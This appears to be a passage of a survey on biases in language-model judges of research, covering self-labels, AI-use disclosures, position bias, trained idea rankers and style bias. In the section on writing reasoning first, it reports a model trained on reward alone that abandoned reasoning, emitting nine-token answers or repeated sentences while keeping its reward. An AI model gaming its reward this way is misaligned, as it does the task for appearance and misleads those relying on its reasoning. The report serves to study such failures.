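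Their labels name no company, which matters because names carry reputations. They summarise an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to disfavour itself.

A weaker cue has given much less consistent results. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three current models rate four of his own texts from 0 to 10 under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Scores under the name of the judge's own family differed from scores under a rival's name by −0.04 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. The effect varied widely between texts. Sonnet rated a book excerpt 0.56 points lower under its own family's name and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. On texts that the models had written, Gemini's preference for its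 own label rose to 0.16 points, while that of the other two was about 0.02. An explicit statement that the work is the judge's own therefore seems to matter more than a product name, although the two studies also used different models and materials.

### The same labels on research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment on research proposals, because judging research is very different from choosing constraints for a story. Each of the ten models wrote three proposals on each of three topics, 90 in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them in a uniform style. The judges scored all 90 blind on scales from 1 to 10, using a review form from an earlier study of machine-generated research ideas. The researchers then formed 85 pairs, each matching a judge's own proposal with one by another model whose blind overall score was within 0.5 points. As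 before, the judge rated each proposal three times under each label.

| Score | Effect of "own" label | p-value | Effect of true authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | < 0.001 | +0.011 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 | −0.014 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | < 0.001 | +0.019 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 | +0.002 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 | +0.125 |

True authorship had no significant effect on any score, and neither did its interaction with the label. The "own" label raised the scores for novelty, excitement and the proposal overall, but lowered the score for feasibility, so the judges were not simply more generous to work labelled as theirs. The feasibility result is the least certain of these four significant effects.

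The label effect is smaller here than on the story selections. The shift of 0.196 points is about 2% of the range of the 1-to-10 scale, whereas the earlier shift of 0.43 was about 7% of the range of the 1-to-7 scale. The smaller shift is close to the 0.18 points estimated above for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's preference between strong and weak universities. The effect may be smaller because the proposals gave the judges more information than a list of twenty sentences, but the changes in form, scale and topics could also explain the difference.

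The replication had only 85 pairs spread over ten judges, too few to show much about any single model. It also lacks a comparison with the blind scores, so it is unclear whether the judges raised the proposals labelled as their own or lowered the others. The judges rated one proposal at a time, and the paper does not report how close the scores were, so readers can't tell how often a shift of 0.2 points would change the order of two proposals.

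### AI-use statements on conference submissions

Both labels in Chae's experiments describe a machine's work. Leysen and colleagues instead asked how LLM reviewers treat papers by people who disclose how much AI helped. They drew 160 ICLR 2027 submissions at random and read the AI-use sections. They excluded one paper that reported AI only as part of its method and sorted the rest by the largest AI contribution each reported. Of these, 61 reported help with the text, 37 help with code, 37 help with the research itself, and 24 an AI that did research work largely on its own. None said that its authors had used no AI.

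For each of these four levels, the researchers wrote one statement closely based on real ones. One says that an AI agent planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the main text, while the authors reviewed each step. The researchers also wrote two extreme statements. The baseline says that the authors used no generative AI, and the other says that AI did everything from the ideas to the writing. They then replaced the body of the AI-use section in 150 of the papers and left the rest of each paper unchanged.

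Six AI reviewers filled in a form based on ICLR's, with an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. The language models only filled in the form in one setting, and in the other they first wrote a review with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. Every reviewer read each version assigned to it twice in each setting, which produced 23,652 reviews and cost about $1,380.

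Saying that AI had helped with the writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's average rating, compared with its rating of the same papers with the no-AI statement. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points. No confidence interval extended more than 0.21 points below zero, so penalties as small as most of the university effects are still possible. To save money, the researchers also did not test the statements about help with code or research on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, two of the three reviewers that penalised an AI agent.

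The table gives the change in rating, compared with the no-AI statement, when the paper credits an AI agent or an AI author.

| Reviewer | AI agent, rating only | AI agent, review first | AI author, rating only | AI author, review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
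| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer significantly penalised the AI author, with Jev's most likely rating falling by an average of 2.42 points. Only Sonnet, Argon and Jev significantly penalised the AI agent, and Jev's most likely rating fell by an average of 0.11 points. These averages come from large changes to the ratings of a minority of papers. When asked for only a rating, Sonnet lowered its rating for 20 papers, raised it for 2 and left it unchanged for the other 128.

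LLM reviewers can penalize papers labeled as machine-written, even though they seem to prefer such papers when no label identifies them. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), unlabeled machine-written papers received higher scores than human-written ones.

Leysen and colleagues also tried naming the agent. Naming ChatGPT lowered ratings more than naming Claude or Gemini in seven of the eight sets of ratings. Jev's probability-weighted rating fell by 0.73 points for ChatGPT but only about 0.3 for the other two. None of the reviewers came from OpenAI, so they may have marked down other models' work, as Chae and colleagues found, or the larger drop may reflect ChatGPT's reputation. Leysen and colleagues did not test whether the differences between names were significant.

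The exact wording may matter too, because each level has only one wording and neighbouring statements differ in more than the AI's role. The AI-author statement is the only statement of AI use in which the authors do not take responsibility for the content, so part of the penalty could be for that. The agent statement is also blunter than most real ones, in which authors tend to write that AI "assisted" with experiments even where it may have run them.

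### From a lower rating to a rejection

Between two readings with the same no-AI statement, Jev's most likely rating changed on 5% of the papers, and Sonnet's rating changed on 6% when it wrote no review. In the other settings, ratings changed on between 10% and 38% of the papers. Some accepted papers would therefore no longer be accepted on a second reading, whatever their AI-use section said.

To allow for this, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of the papers, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. They used one no-AI review of each paper to choose which to accept. They then took one accepted paper at a time and replaced its review with a review of the version that credits an AI agent. As a control, they replaced it with the other no-AI review. The difference between the rejection rates after these two replacements is the effect of the statement beyond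 noise.

The agent statement made Sonnet without a written review reject 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than re-reviewing alone did (95% interval 7 to 33). The increase was 16 percentage points for Argon and 13 for Jev. Sonnet's penalty of 0.19 points therefore led to about as many extra rejections as Argon's penalty of 0.48. The number of extra rejections depends on the size of the penalty, how many papers lie near the acceptance line, and how steadily the reviewer rates them.

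Jev's probabilities allow the same comparison between hard and soft ratings that Macharla Vasu and colleagues made for universities. Its soft rating takes 111 different values across the papers, while its hard rating takes at most six. If a venue ranked papers by the soft rating, 77 percentage points more of the accepted papers would be rejected with the agent statement than with re-reviewing alone, compared with 13 for the hard rating. The soft rating fell for 144 of the 150 papers, and the ratings were so close together that even a small fall was enough for a paper to lose its place among the accepted papers.

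The simulation covers one author who discloses using an AI agent while everyone else claims to have used no AI. If all papers carried the same disclosure and their scores fell by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Real conferences also combine several reviews with an area chair's judgment.

### Should a disclosed AI agent lower the rating?

A reviewer might have good reason to trust experiments less when an AI planned and ran them. We can estimate how much less with the formula used above for authors' records, which combines a reading of the paper with background expectations. If the reading gets a weight of 0.9, Argon's penalty of 0.48 points would be justified only if papers with AI-run experiments were on average 4.8 points worse out of 10. Gemini Flash's penalty of 4.12 points for an AI author would require a gap of 41 points, which is impossible on this scale. But a weight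 of 0.9 is probably too high, because these reviewers disagreed a lot about which papers were better (the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66). With a weight of 0.5, a gap of about one point would justify Argon's penalty, but Flash's would still require a gap of more than eight points.

Leysen and colleagues object to the penalty for a different reason. They argue that a reviewer who doubts an AI agent's work should examine the evidence, code and data more closely. Their AI reviewers had just read the paper's experiments but lowered its rating without checking the code or data. The researchers compare this to marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. Double-blind review already hides such facts about people from reviewers, and Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could collect AI-use statements without showing them to the AI reviewer.

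The comparison with a student is imperfect because a supervisor usually knows how a student's work tends to go wrong, and people have much less experience with AI agents. The reviewers also had only the paper, so they could not have run the code. They could still have looked harder for inconsistencies or asked the authors for the code, but a rating does not show whether they did.

The penalty also gives authors a reason to understate what the AI did. He and Bu (2026), as summarised by Leysen and colleagues, looked for statistical signs of AI use in journal papers from early 2025 and found roughly 40 papers with such signs for each one that disclosed it. An AI-use statement is therefore a poor guide to which papers relied on AI, and a reviewer that acts on it mostly penalises authors for disclosing their AI use.

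### Writing the review before the rating

A model's rating might depend more on the paper and less on a label if the model has to set out the paper's strengths and weaknesses first. The results from Gemini 3.8 Flash are the best evidence for this. Without a written review, the AI-author statement lowered its average rating from 8.08 (accept) to about 4 (borderline reject). When Flash wrote a review first, the statement lowered the rating by 0.51 points. The papers and statements were the same, and Flash typically produced no hidden reasoning in either setting, so the likely reason is the review, which puts several paragraphs about the research between the paper and the rating.

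Apart from Flash's drop, no penalty changed by more than 0.23 points. In nine of the ten comparisons in the table above, the rating was closer to the no-AI rating after a review. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro's AI-author penalty, which grew from 0.42 to 0.47. The paper does not test the differences between the two settings, and the small ones could be noise. Claude Haiku also produced a median of about 2,100 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning before a written review and typically none before a bare rating, so its improvement could come from the reasoning, the review or both.

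All five language models still significantly penalised the AI author after writing a review, and Sonnet and Argon still penalised the AI agent. The remaining penalty may be harder to notice because the review lists weaknesses that seem to explain it. The AI-use statement could have influenced that list too, as a university's name could.

Leysen and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort and did not test whether more reasoning would help. Chae and colleagues used high reasoning effort wherever a model offered it, and the labels still changed the scores. Their output format put each score before its explanation, so only hidden reasoning could have corrected the score.

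Results on general text are mixed. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, told a small Qwen 3 model that an answer came from Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. Its verdicts were consistent 93.2% of the time with reasoning and 91.2% without, though reasoning made them slightly less consistent on the hardest chat questions. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 became much less accurate when it was falsely told that most people preferred the wrong answer. In its reasoning, it began with an independent assessment and gradually shifted to the supposed majority view.

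The kind of writing a judge does before its verdict may matter more than the amount. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare pairs of equivalent summaries with labels saying whether a language model or an older method had produced them. The labels were swapped at first and then corrected. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it after the correction in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them to judge by accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped (76% to 82%). The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges first had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without revising the notes. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and nobody has tried the method on the AI-use statements.

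The two main studies show that the labels influence the scores, but neither examined whether the text written with those scores mentions the labels. In the labelled story experiment, Chae's judges wrote two or three sentences of reasons for each of some 19,000 scores, but the paper reports no analysis of them. Leysen and colleagues collected more than 10,000 written reviews and commented only that, in a few papers, the reviewers noticed a mismatch between the new statement and the rest of the text. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) checked this for expert, human and machine labels on general text, and reports that the judges' reasons did not cite them.

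## Tests of models that choose the better of two research ideas

A model that compares two ideas has to read one of them first, so their order is a cue in every comparison. An editor can't remove this cue as they could an author's name or an AI-use statement. To measure its effect, researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and check whether the model picks the same idea.

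### Position bias and position consistency

Position bias is a preference for whichever candidate occupies a particular slot. Position consistency is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the same candidate in both orders. In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of ideas in both orders, and experiments later show which idea in each pair works better. Its choices are as follows:

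- In 45 pairs it picks the better idea both times.
- In 5 pairs it picks the worse idea both times.
- In 44 pairs it picks the first slot both times.
- In 6 pairs it picks the second slot both times.

Suppose the better idea comes first in half the pairs of each kind. The judge is then right on 45 + 22 + 3 = 70 pairs in either order, so a researcher who tried only one order would report 70% accuracy. But the judge is right in both orders on only 45 pairs, and its position consistency is 50%. Of its 200 choices, 138 (69%) went to the first slot. The split of 44 to 6 among the inconsistent pairs is far too uneven to be noise by McNemar's test, which also applies to university names.

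In an inconsistent pair, the judge picks each idea once, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If the judge never declares a tie, it follows that

accuracy in both orders = average accuracy in one order − ½ × (1 − consistency)

which here gives 70% − 25% = 45%. A judge that tosses a coin is right in both orders 25% of the time, and a judge that always picks the first slot is never right in both. A judge that always picks the longer idea is perfectly consistent, and it scores 50% if length has nothing to do with quality. Requiring the right answer in both orders therefore penalises position bias but does nothing about a bias towards some feature of the idea itself.

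GPT-4o closely resembles the invented judge. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared language models' verdicts with human experts' on pairs of machine-written research proposals. They tested 11 of the models on 500 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4o matched the experts on overall quality 62.6% of the time in one order and 60.9% in the other, but gave the same verdict in both orders only 45.0% of the time. If we ignore ties, which these judges could declare, the formula implies that GPT-4o matched the experts in both orders on about 34% of comparisons.

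The other ten judges chose the same idea in both orders in 70.6% to 92.5% of the comparisons. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max both matched the experts about 67% of the time in either order, so they would score about the same on a test that used only one order. But DeepSeek V3.2 was consistent on 71.3% of the comparisons and Qwen3-Max on 92.5%, so they matched the experts in both orders roughly 53% and 63% of the time, respectively. A consistency rate alone does not show which position a judge prefers or how much of the inconsistency is noise.

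### Training a small model on benchmark results

An idea ranker can be judged by whether it agrees with experts or by whether the idea it chose went on to perform better. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took results from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their scores on machine-learning benchmarks. They started from 1,918 leaderboards, almost all in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models. A language model described each method from its paper, leaving out results, names and dates. The researchers checked the descriptions in the test set against the papers, found about 8% incorrect and 4% incomplete, and corrected or removed those.

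They then paired methods from the same leaderboard and sorted the pairs by the gap between the two scores. The scores in the hardest pairs were about one standard deviation apart, and those in the easiest about three. This produced 11,488 pairs, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. The model receives the benchmark's research goal and descriptions of the two methods, and must pick the one that scored higher. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the higher-scoring method regardless of which description comes first.

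The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, and compared them with larger models that had no special training for the task. The first and last columns of figures below come from the paper, and the consistency rates were calculated from its counts of consistent pairs.

| Model | Right in both orders | Consistent | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
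| Qwen3-8B, untrained, direct answer | 20.1% | 29.1% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25.3% | 40.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, direct answer | 77.1% | 94.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, direct answer | 30.0% | 51.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, direct answer | 56.5% | 70.1% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 40.7% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 89.0% | 68.7% |

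Untrained Qwen scored below the 25% expected from a coin toss, mainly because of position bias. By the formula above, it was right about 56% of the time in a single order, slightly better than chance. When it chose the same idea in both orders, it was right about as often as GPT-5, although those pairs may have been easier.

Training made Qwen's choices more consistent and more accurate. Consistency probably improved because the researchers included every training pair in both orders, so favoring either position gave no advantage on average. But the same training left Llama inconsistent on 30% of the test pairs.

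The results were much weaker on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, drawn from papers from 2024 onwards. The trained direct-answer Qwen chose the better idea in both orders for 45.7% of pairs, and GPT-5 did so for 46.0%. Qwen chose the same idea in both orders for about 80% of pairs, so in a single order it was right only about 56% of the time. Much of what it had learned seems to apply to NLP leaderboards and not to research ideas in general.

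### Writing the reasoning first

Mule and colleagues also wanted a model that explains its choice, so they used reinforcement learning to train some versions of Qwen to write reasoning before the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, and the rewarded ones become more likely. A correct choice earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and following the required format earned up to 1 more. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

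One version was trained on this reward alone. The others were first trained on examples of reasoning, either 170 explanations from papers that had compared both methods or 2,738 examples written by GPT-5 in cases where it had picked the winner. Before reinforcement learning, training on the papers' explanations gave a score of 37.5%, and training on GPT-5's examples gave 25.5%. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning versions scored between 68.9% and 72.7%, compared with 77.1% for the version that answered directly.

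Reasoning had a mixed effect in the other tests. Before training, it helped Qwen slightly and made Llama slightly worse. GPT-5 improved from 57.7% to 61.1% as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. On the pairs from other fields, the best reasoning version scored 49.1%, a little above the version that answered directly. The advantage of answering directly may therefore depend on how closely the test resembles the training data.

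Accuracy is also a poor measure of the quality of a model's reasoning. Mule and colleagues read the models' responses and found that the version trained on reward alone had stopped reasoning partway through training. Its responses shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and an answer, while its rewards recovered to their earlier level. After the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences before answering.

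In one of their examples, this model repeatedly writes the same sentence about one of the two methods, then picks the better method. A version trained on the papers' explanations writes a coherent argument about the same pair but picks the worse method. It argues as if one method were a large model and the other a cut-down version of it, though this is in neither description.

### Length and age as shortcuts

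A trained ranker might have learned that longer descriptions or newer methods tend to win. Mule and colleagues tested this by comparing accuracy on pairs where the idea with the longer description won and pairs where the one with the shorter description won. They did the same for newer and older ideas. A model that favours long descriptions will do better when the idea with the longer description is the right answer. In all the figures below, a pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders.

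| Trained version of Qwen3-8B | Longer won | Shorter won | Newer won | Older won | Same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 78.5% | 75.8% | 84.9% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| Reasoning, reward alone | 78.7% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 73.0% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning, papers' examples, DAPO | 77.4% | 64.7% | 78.2% | 60.5% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning, papers' examples, Dr. GRPO | 73.8% | 69.0% | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.4% |
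| Reasoning, GPT-5's examples | 72.7% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 78.9% | 53.5% |

(DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two methods of reinforcement learning. The second and fifth versions also used DAPO.)

The direct version showed no significant length bias. It was 2.7 percentage points more accurate when the longer idea won than when the shorter one did (95% interval −2.8 to 8.3). The three DAPO versions were significantly more accurate when the longer idea won, two of them by more than 12 points. Yet length barely predicted the winner in the training data, where the longer idea won 52% of the time. A longer description may give a reasoning model more features to list as advantages, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

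Age predicted the winner much better, with the newer idea winning 72% of the test-set pairs from different years. A rule that always picked the newer idea, and made an arbitrary but consistent choice when both came from the same year, would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The descriptions contained no dates, but a model trained on many papers can often distinguish older techniques from recent ones.

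Mule and colleagues report a significant preference for newer ideas in four of the five versions. They compare pairs that the newer idea won with a group that combines pairs the older idea won and pairs from the same year. Same-year pairs cannot show a preference for newer ideas, and most versions did worst on them. Without those pairs, the gap between results when the newer idea won and when the older idea won remains large for the direct version (15 points) and for the DAPO version trained on papers' examples (18 points). It shrinks to 5 points or less for two others, and the version trained on GPT-5's examples did better when the older idea won.

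The researchers argue that the preference for newer methods is reasonable because newer methods do tend to score higher. The same argument is made for considering an author's record, and in this case the training data support it. However, someone choosing which experiments to run next is usually comparing ideas that are all new, so the same-year pairs are a better guide to how a ranker would do at that task. The direct version got 65.4% of these pairs right, so it must have learned something besides age.

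### Pairs taken from the same paper

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, paired only methods that the same paper had compared. This avoided much of the problem with leaderboards, where methods often differ in more than the idea because one team may have used a larger model or more data. They collected papers from leading conferences on NLP, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted each paper's goal and results and summarised the ideas without their results. It summarised the older methods in a comparison from their original papers, because authors tend to describe their competitors briefly and perhaps unfairly.

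Each pair of ideas needed results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. The researchers used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and over four rounds of cross-checking, the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

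The system combines a search for related papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the winners of past comparisons. It picked the better idea in both presentation orders for 77.0% of the test pairs, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues describe models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, because a random guesser would score 50% only if it kept the same choice when the order was swapped. If it guessed again for each order, it would score 25%.

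Training GPT-4.1 to reason before answering did not improve its accuracy in this study. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that had led to the right answer, and its accuracy was about 48%. They suspect the reasoning was often poor because the model was close to guessing when it wrote the examples. Filtering by the answer does not remove bad arguments that happen to reach the right one.

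In a smaller comparison, 25 NLP researchers predicted the winners of 45 pairs, with five voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen before. Both results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to estimate the size of the advantage.

### How strong the three stress tests are

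Wen and colleagues then tested whether the system relied on the age of an idea, the length of its description or the fame of a lab. For age and length, they compared accuracy on different groups of pairs, as Mule and colleagues later did. They report that age made little difference and that the system slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions, though it could still reject such ideas when they did not work.

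Papers usually report that their own method beats older ones, so a model could do well on pairs from a single paper by working out which method the paper promotes. Such a model would fail when the older idea won. The reported result of the age test is evidence against this shortcut, though the pairs that older ideas win may differ from the rest in other ways.

Splitting pairs by length has a similar weakness. Longer ideas may be more complicated, and it may be harder to recognise that a complicated idea will fail than that a simple one will. Accuracy could then differ with length even if the model had no preference for longer or shorter ideas. A stronger test would be to lengthen one description without adding information and check whether the model's choice changes.

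In the lab-name test, Wen and colleagues added the names of ten famous labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the summaries of the losing ideas. If the system favoured famous labs, it would choose some of these ideas and its accuracy would drop. The researchers report that the system was robust to the added names. Because this test changed the input but kept the ideas the same, it is better evidence about cause than either of the other two tests.

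The test could still miss a modest bias. Names can lower accuracy only by reversing the system's choice on some of the 77% of pairs it was getting right. Prestige changed 3% to 7% of the simulated decisions on full papers, and an effect of that size would lower accuracy here by only a few percentage points. The system may also treat a name added to a summary as stray text instead of a statement about who did the work. The probabilities behind each choice would reveal shifts too small to change the choice, as the soft ratings of papers did.

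Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest other shortcuts the system might be using. The model compared small samples of ideas that the system had preferred and rejected, and proposed differences between them, of which 289 were suitable for testing. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the suspected feature and 68.5% of the time when it did not. The published example closest to length was more detail and technical depth in the description, for which the figures were 77.9% and 70.6%.

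The researchers cleared 255 of the 289 features, but their standard was lenient. They flagged a feature only if accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where it pointed to the wrong idea. One feature passed with accuracies of 83.2% and 64.6%, a gap of almost 19 points. Such gaps may sometimes be justified, because a feature that often accompanies success is useful evidence. The paper acknowledges that the system may still rely on irrelevant features.

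### Human experts also prefer longer proposals

A model's preference for length is easier to interpret when compared with a human preference. Chen and colleagues asked 105 computer scientists to compare research proposals written by language models and research agents. Each system received the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references and proposed a new method. Without knowing which system had written each proposal, the experts chose the better one, declared a tie or called both bad, first on overall quality and then on four narrower criteria.

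To reduce the effect of real differences in quality, Chen and colleagues looked only at comparisons between systems with similar ratings. The table shows how often the longer proposal won. The figures for language models leave out ties.

| Criterion | Experts chose the longer | Language models chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Novelty | 52.8% | 58.8% |
| Feasibility | 56.5% | 50.9% |
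| Significance | 55.6% | 62.0% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 58.1% |

The models preferred longer proposals somewhat more than the experts did on overall quality, novelty and significance, but less on feasibility. Neither preference is necessarily a bias, because proposals that specify their loss function and experiments are usually longer, and the experts were told to reward such detail under specificity. A preference for length is harder to defend for novelty, where the models' exceeded the experts' by six points. Experiments that rewrite an idea in a different style while keeping its content fixed can separate length from detail more cleanly.

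Chen and colleagues tested 14 models as judges. On overall quality, the models matched the experts' verdicts between 59.5% (GPT-4o) and 72.6% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) of the time. Random guessing would score 50.6% on this measure, which gives half a point when the experts declared a tie. The models did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. These judges are now several generations old, so current models may do better.

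Chen and colleagues conclude that language models cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. But when two experts judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. If this figure is comparable to the models' rates of agreement with experts, most of the models matched an expert's verdict more often than another expert would have. Some of the models' apparent errors reflect disagreement among experts about which proposal is better. Scoring the models against experimental results avoids this problem.

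### What training on outcomes does to a bias

Training on results discourages a bias only when the bias lowers accuracy. Suppose a ranker cannot tell which method is better in 20 of 100 pairs and picks the longer description each time. If length is unrelated to success, it gets about 10 of the 20 right, the same as by tossing a coin, so training does not discourage the habit. The bias reduces the ranker's reward only when length overrides better evidence.

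The version of Qwen trained on reward alone fits this account. It did better when the longer idea won, by about 20 points on the hardest pairs, 2.5 on the medium ones and less than 1 on the easiest. The DAPO version that was first trained on papers' explanations fits less well because, for that version, the difference was also large on the easiest pairs. When a cue does predict the result, as age did on the leaderboards, training on outcomes rewards a model for using it.

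Only the position tests compare the same models before and after training, and they show a large improvement for Qwen and a smaller one for Llama. Mule and colleagues report the length and age tests only for trained models. Wen and colleagues discuss their lab-name test only for the trained system, so its resilience to lab names may come from the training or predate it. The training summaries were supposed to describe only the ideas, so the system probably had little opportunity to learn from the results whether a famous lab's name helped predict the better idea.

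There is even less evidence about the written reasons. Wen's system gives a choice without an explanation, and Chen and colleagues analyse only their judges' verdicts. Mule and colleagues read some of their models' reasoning and found that the Dr. GRPO version sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea "more recent", although neither description gave a date. Those explanations at least mention a possible shortcut. Mule and colleagues did not count how often this happened or check whether the versions that favoured longer ideas ever gave length as a reason.

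## Evidence on length, style and machine-written text

Researchers can separate the effect of length or style from that of content by rewriting an idea in another style without changing its content and having a model score both versions. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 600 ideas from papers at ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains fifteen versions of each idea.

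### Fifteen versions of one idea

One version is the original text. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote the other fourteen:

- a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric, which serve as references;
- five versions in a different style (longer, visionary, overconfident, stressing novelty, stressing applications), and a sixth that combines vision, novelty and applications;
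- a hollow version without the supporting content, a flawed version with weaknesses in its logic, and an enriched version with more information;
- three mixtures, namely a hollow idea with visionary framing and claims of novelty, a flawed idea stated confidently, and an enriched idea at greater length.

In an invented example, the plain version proposes a small neural network that predicts battery failure from charging data. The visionary version proposes the same network as the start of a new era in clean energy. A hollow version with visionary framing still describes a new era in clean energy but leaves out the network.

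Six models, four general-purpose and two built for reviewing papers, scored the versions on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Each model scored the ideas on their own, then with titles and abstracts from the field's literature, and then with the 50 papers most relevant to each idea.

### What the three measures compute

The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how far a change of style moves the score. If J is the judge's score, the index for one style is the average, over ideas and criteria, of

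|(J(style) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain))|

The plain version's score cancels out, so the index is the average of |J(style) − J(paraphrase)|, the distance between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase. The paraphrase is a sensible reference because DeepSeek-V3 wrote both it and the styled version, so rewriting alone cannot explain the difference.

But the SBI uses absolute values, so it loses the direction of the change and counts noise as bias. Suppose a judge gives every paraphrase a 7 and gives the visionary versions a 6 or an 8 at random. It has no preference for either style, yet its SBI is 1. Scoring the same text twice would have shown how much of the index is noise, but the paper reports no such baseline.

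The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the better idea the higher score. The pairs compare enriched ideas with plain ones, and plain ideas with hollow or flawed ones. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the same share for pairs in which the better idea is in plain language and the worse one has persuasive packaging. Ties count as failures in both. A judge that gives every idea the same score therefore has an ideal SBI of 0, but its SRR and AWR are also 0. OpenReviewer, one of the two reviewing models, came close to this when it had the field's literature, with an SBI of 0.078 and an SRR and AWR of 0.

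Averaged over the four general-purpose models and the three settings, the SBI was 0.566, the SRR 50.4% and the AWR 55.4%. The paper does not give the scale of the scores, so the SBI is hard to compare with the effects of universities or labels. Part of the SBI is probably not bias, because clarity scores moved most, by 1.185, and they should move when a text is padded or overblown and therefore less clear. If the five criteria have equal weight, the other four moved by about 0.41 on average.

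The low recognition rates are a more serious problem than the SBI. Llama 3.1 8B gave the better idea the higher score in only 14% of pairs, so it must usually have scored the two equally or scored the worse idea higher. Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model, gave the better idea the higher score in 80%. Adding the 50 relevant papers cut the average SBI from 0.73 to 0.32, but the SRR also fell, from 54% to 44%, so the scores may simply have moved closer together.

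The individual rates are also less precise than they look. The paper reports a "standard error" beside each one, but these figures equal p(1 − p)/100, the variance of a rate p measured on 100 comparisons. The actual standard error is the square root, about 5 percentage points for a rate near one half, so a ten-point difference between two single results could easily be noise.

### Which ideas reach the top of the list

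Someone who can test only 30 of 600 ideas cares less about scores than about which ideas make the list. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each ranking with the top of the ranking for the plain versions. The top 5 changed by 4.6% and the top 30 by 15.9%. If these percentages are shares of places on the list, about five of the top 30 ideas were there because of the style.

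Some of those ideas would have changed rank even if the judge had scored the same text twice, and the paper does not report how many.

### Did the content stay the same?

All of this depends on DeepSeek-V3 having changed only the style. To check, two annotators compared rewritten ideas with their sources and settled disagreements without seeing the judges' scores. According to the paper's text, 93.1% of 320 pairs kept the scientific substance and 90.9% seemed equally good. The table covers only 240 pairs and gives 92.5% and 89.7%. Every version in the table has 40 pairs, so the missing 80 may belong to the two styles it omits, novelty and applications.

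The annotators found that 97.5% of the paraphrases kept the substance of the source, compared with 87.5% of the versions combining vision, novelty and applications. They judged that 7 of 40 combined versions differed from the source in quality, so some of the difference in scores may be deserved. Scores for the longer versions are also hard to interpret, because DeepSeek-V3 lengthened ideas by adding detail, which a judge could reasonably treat as content.

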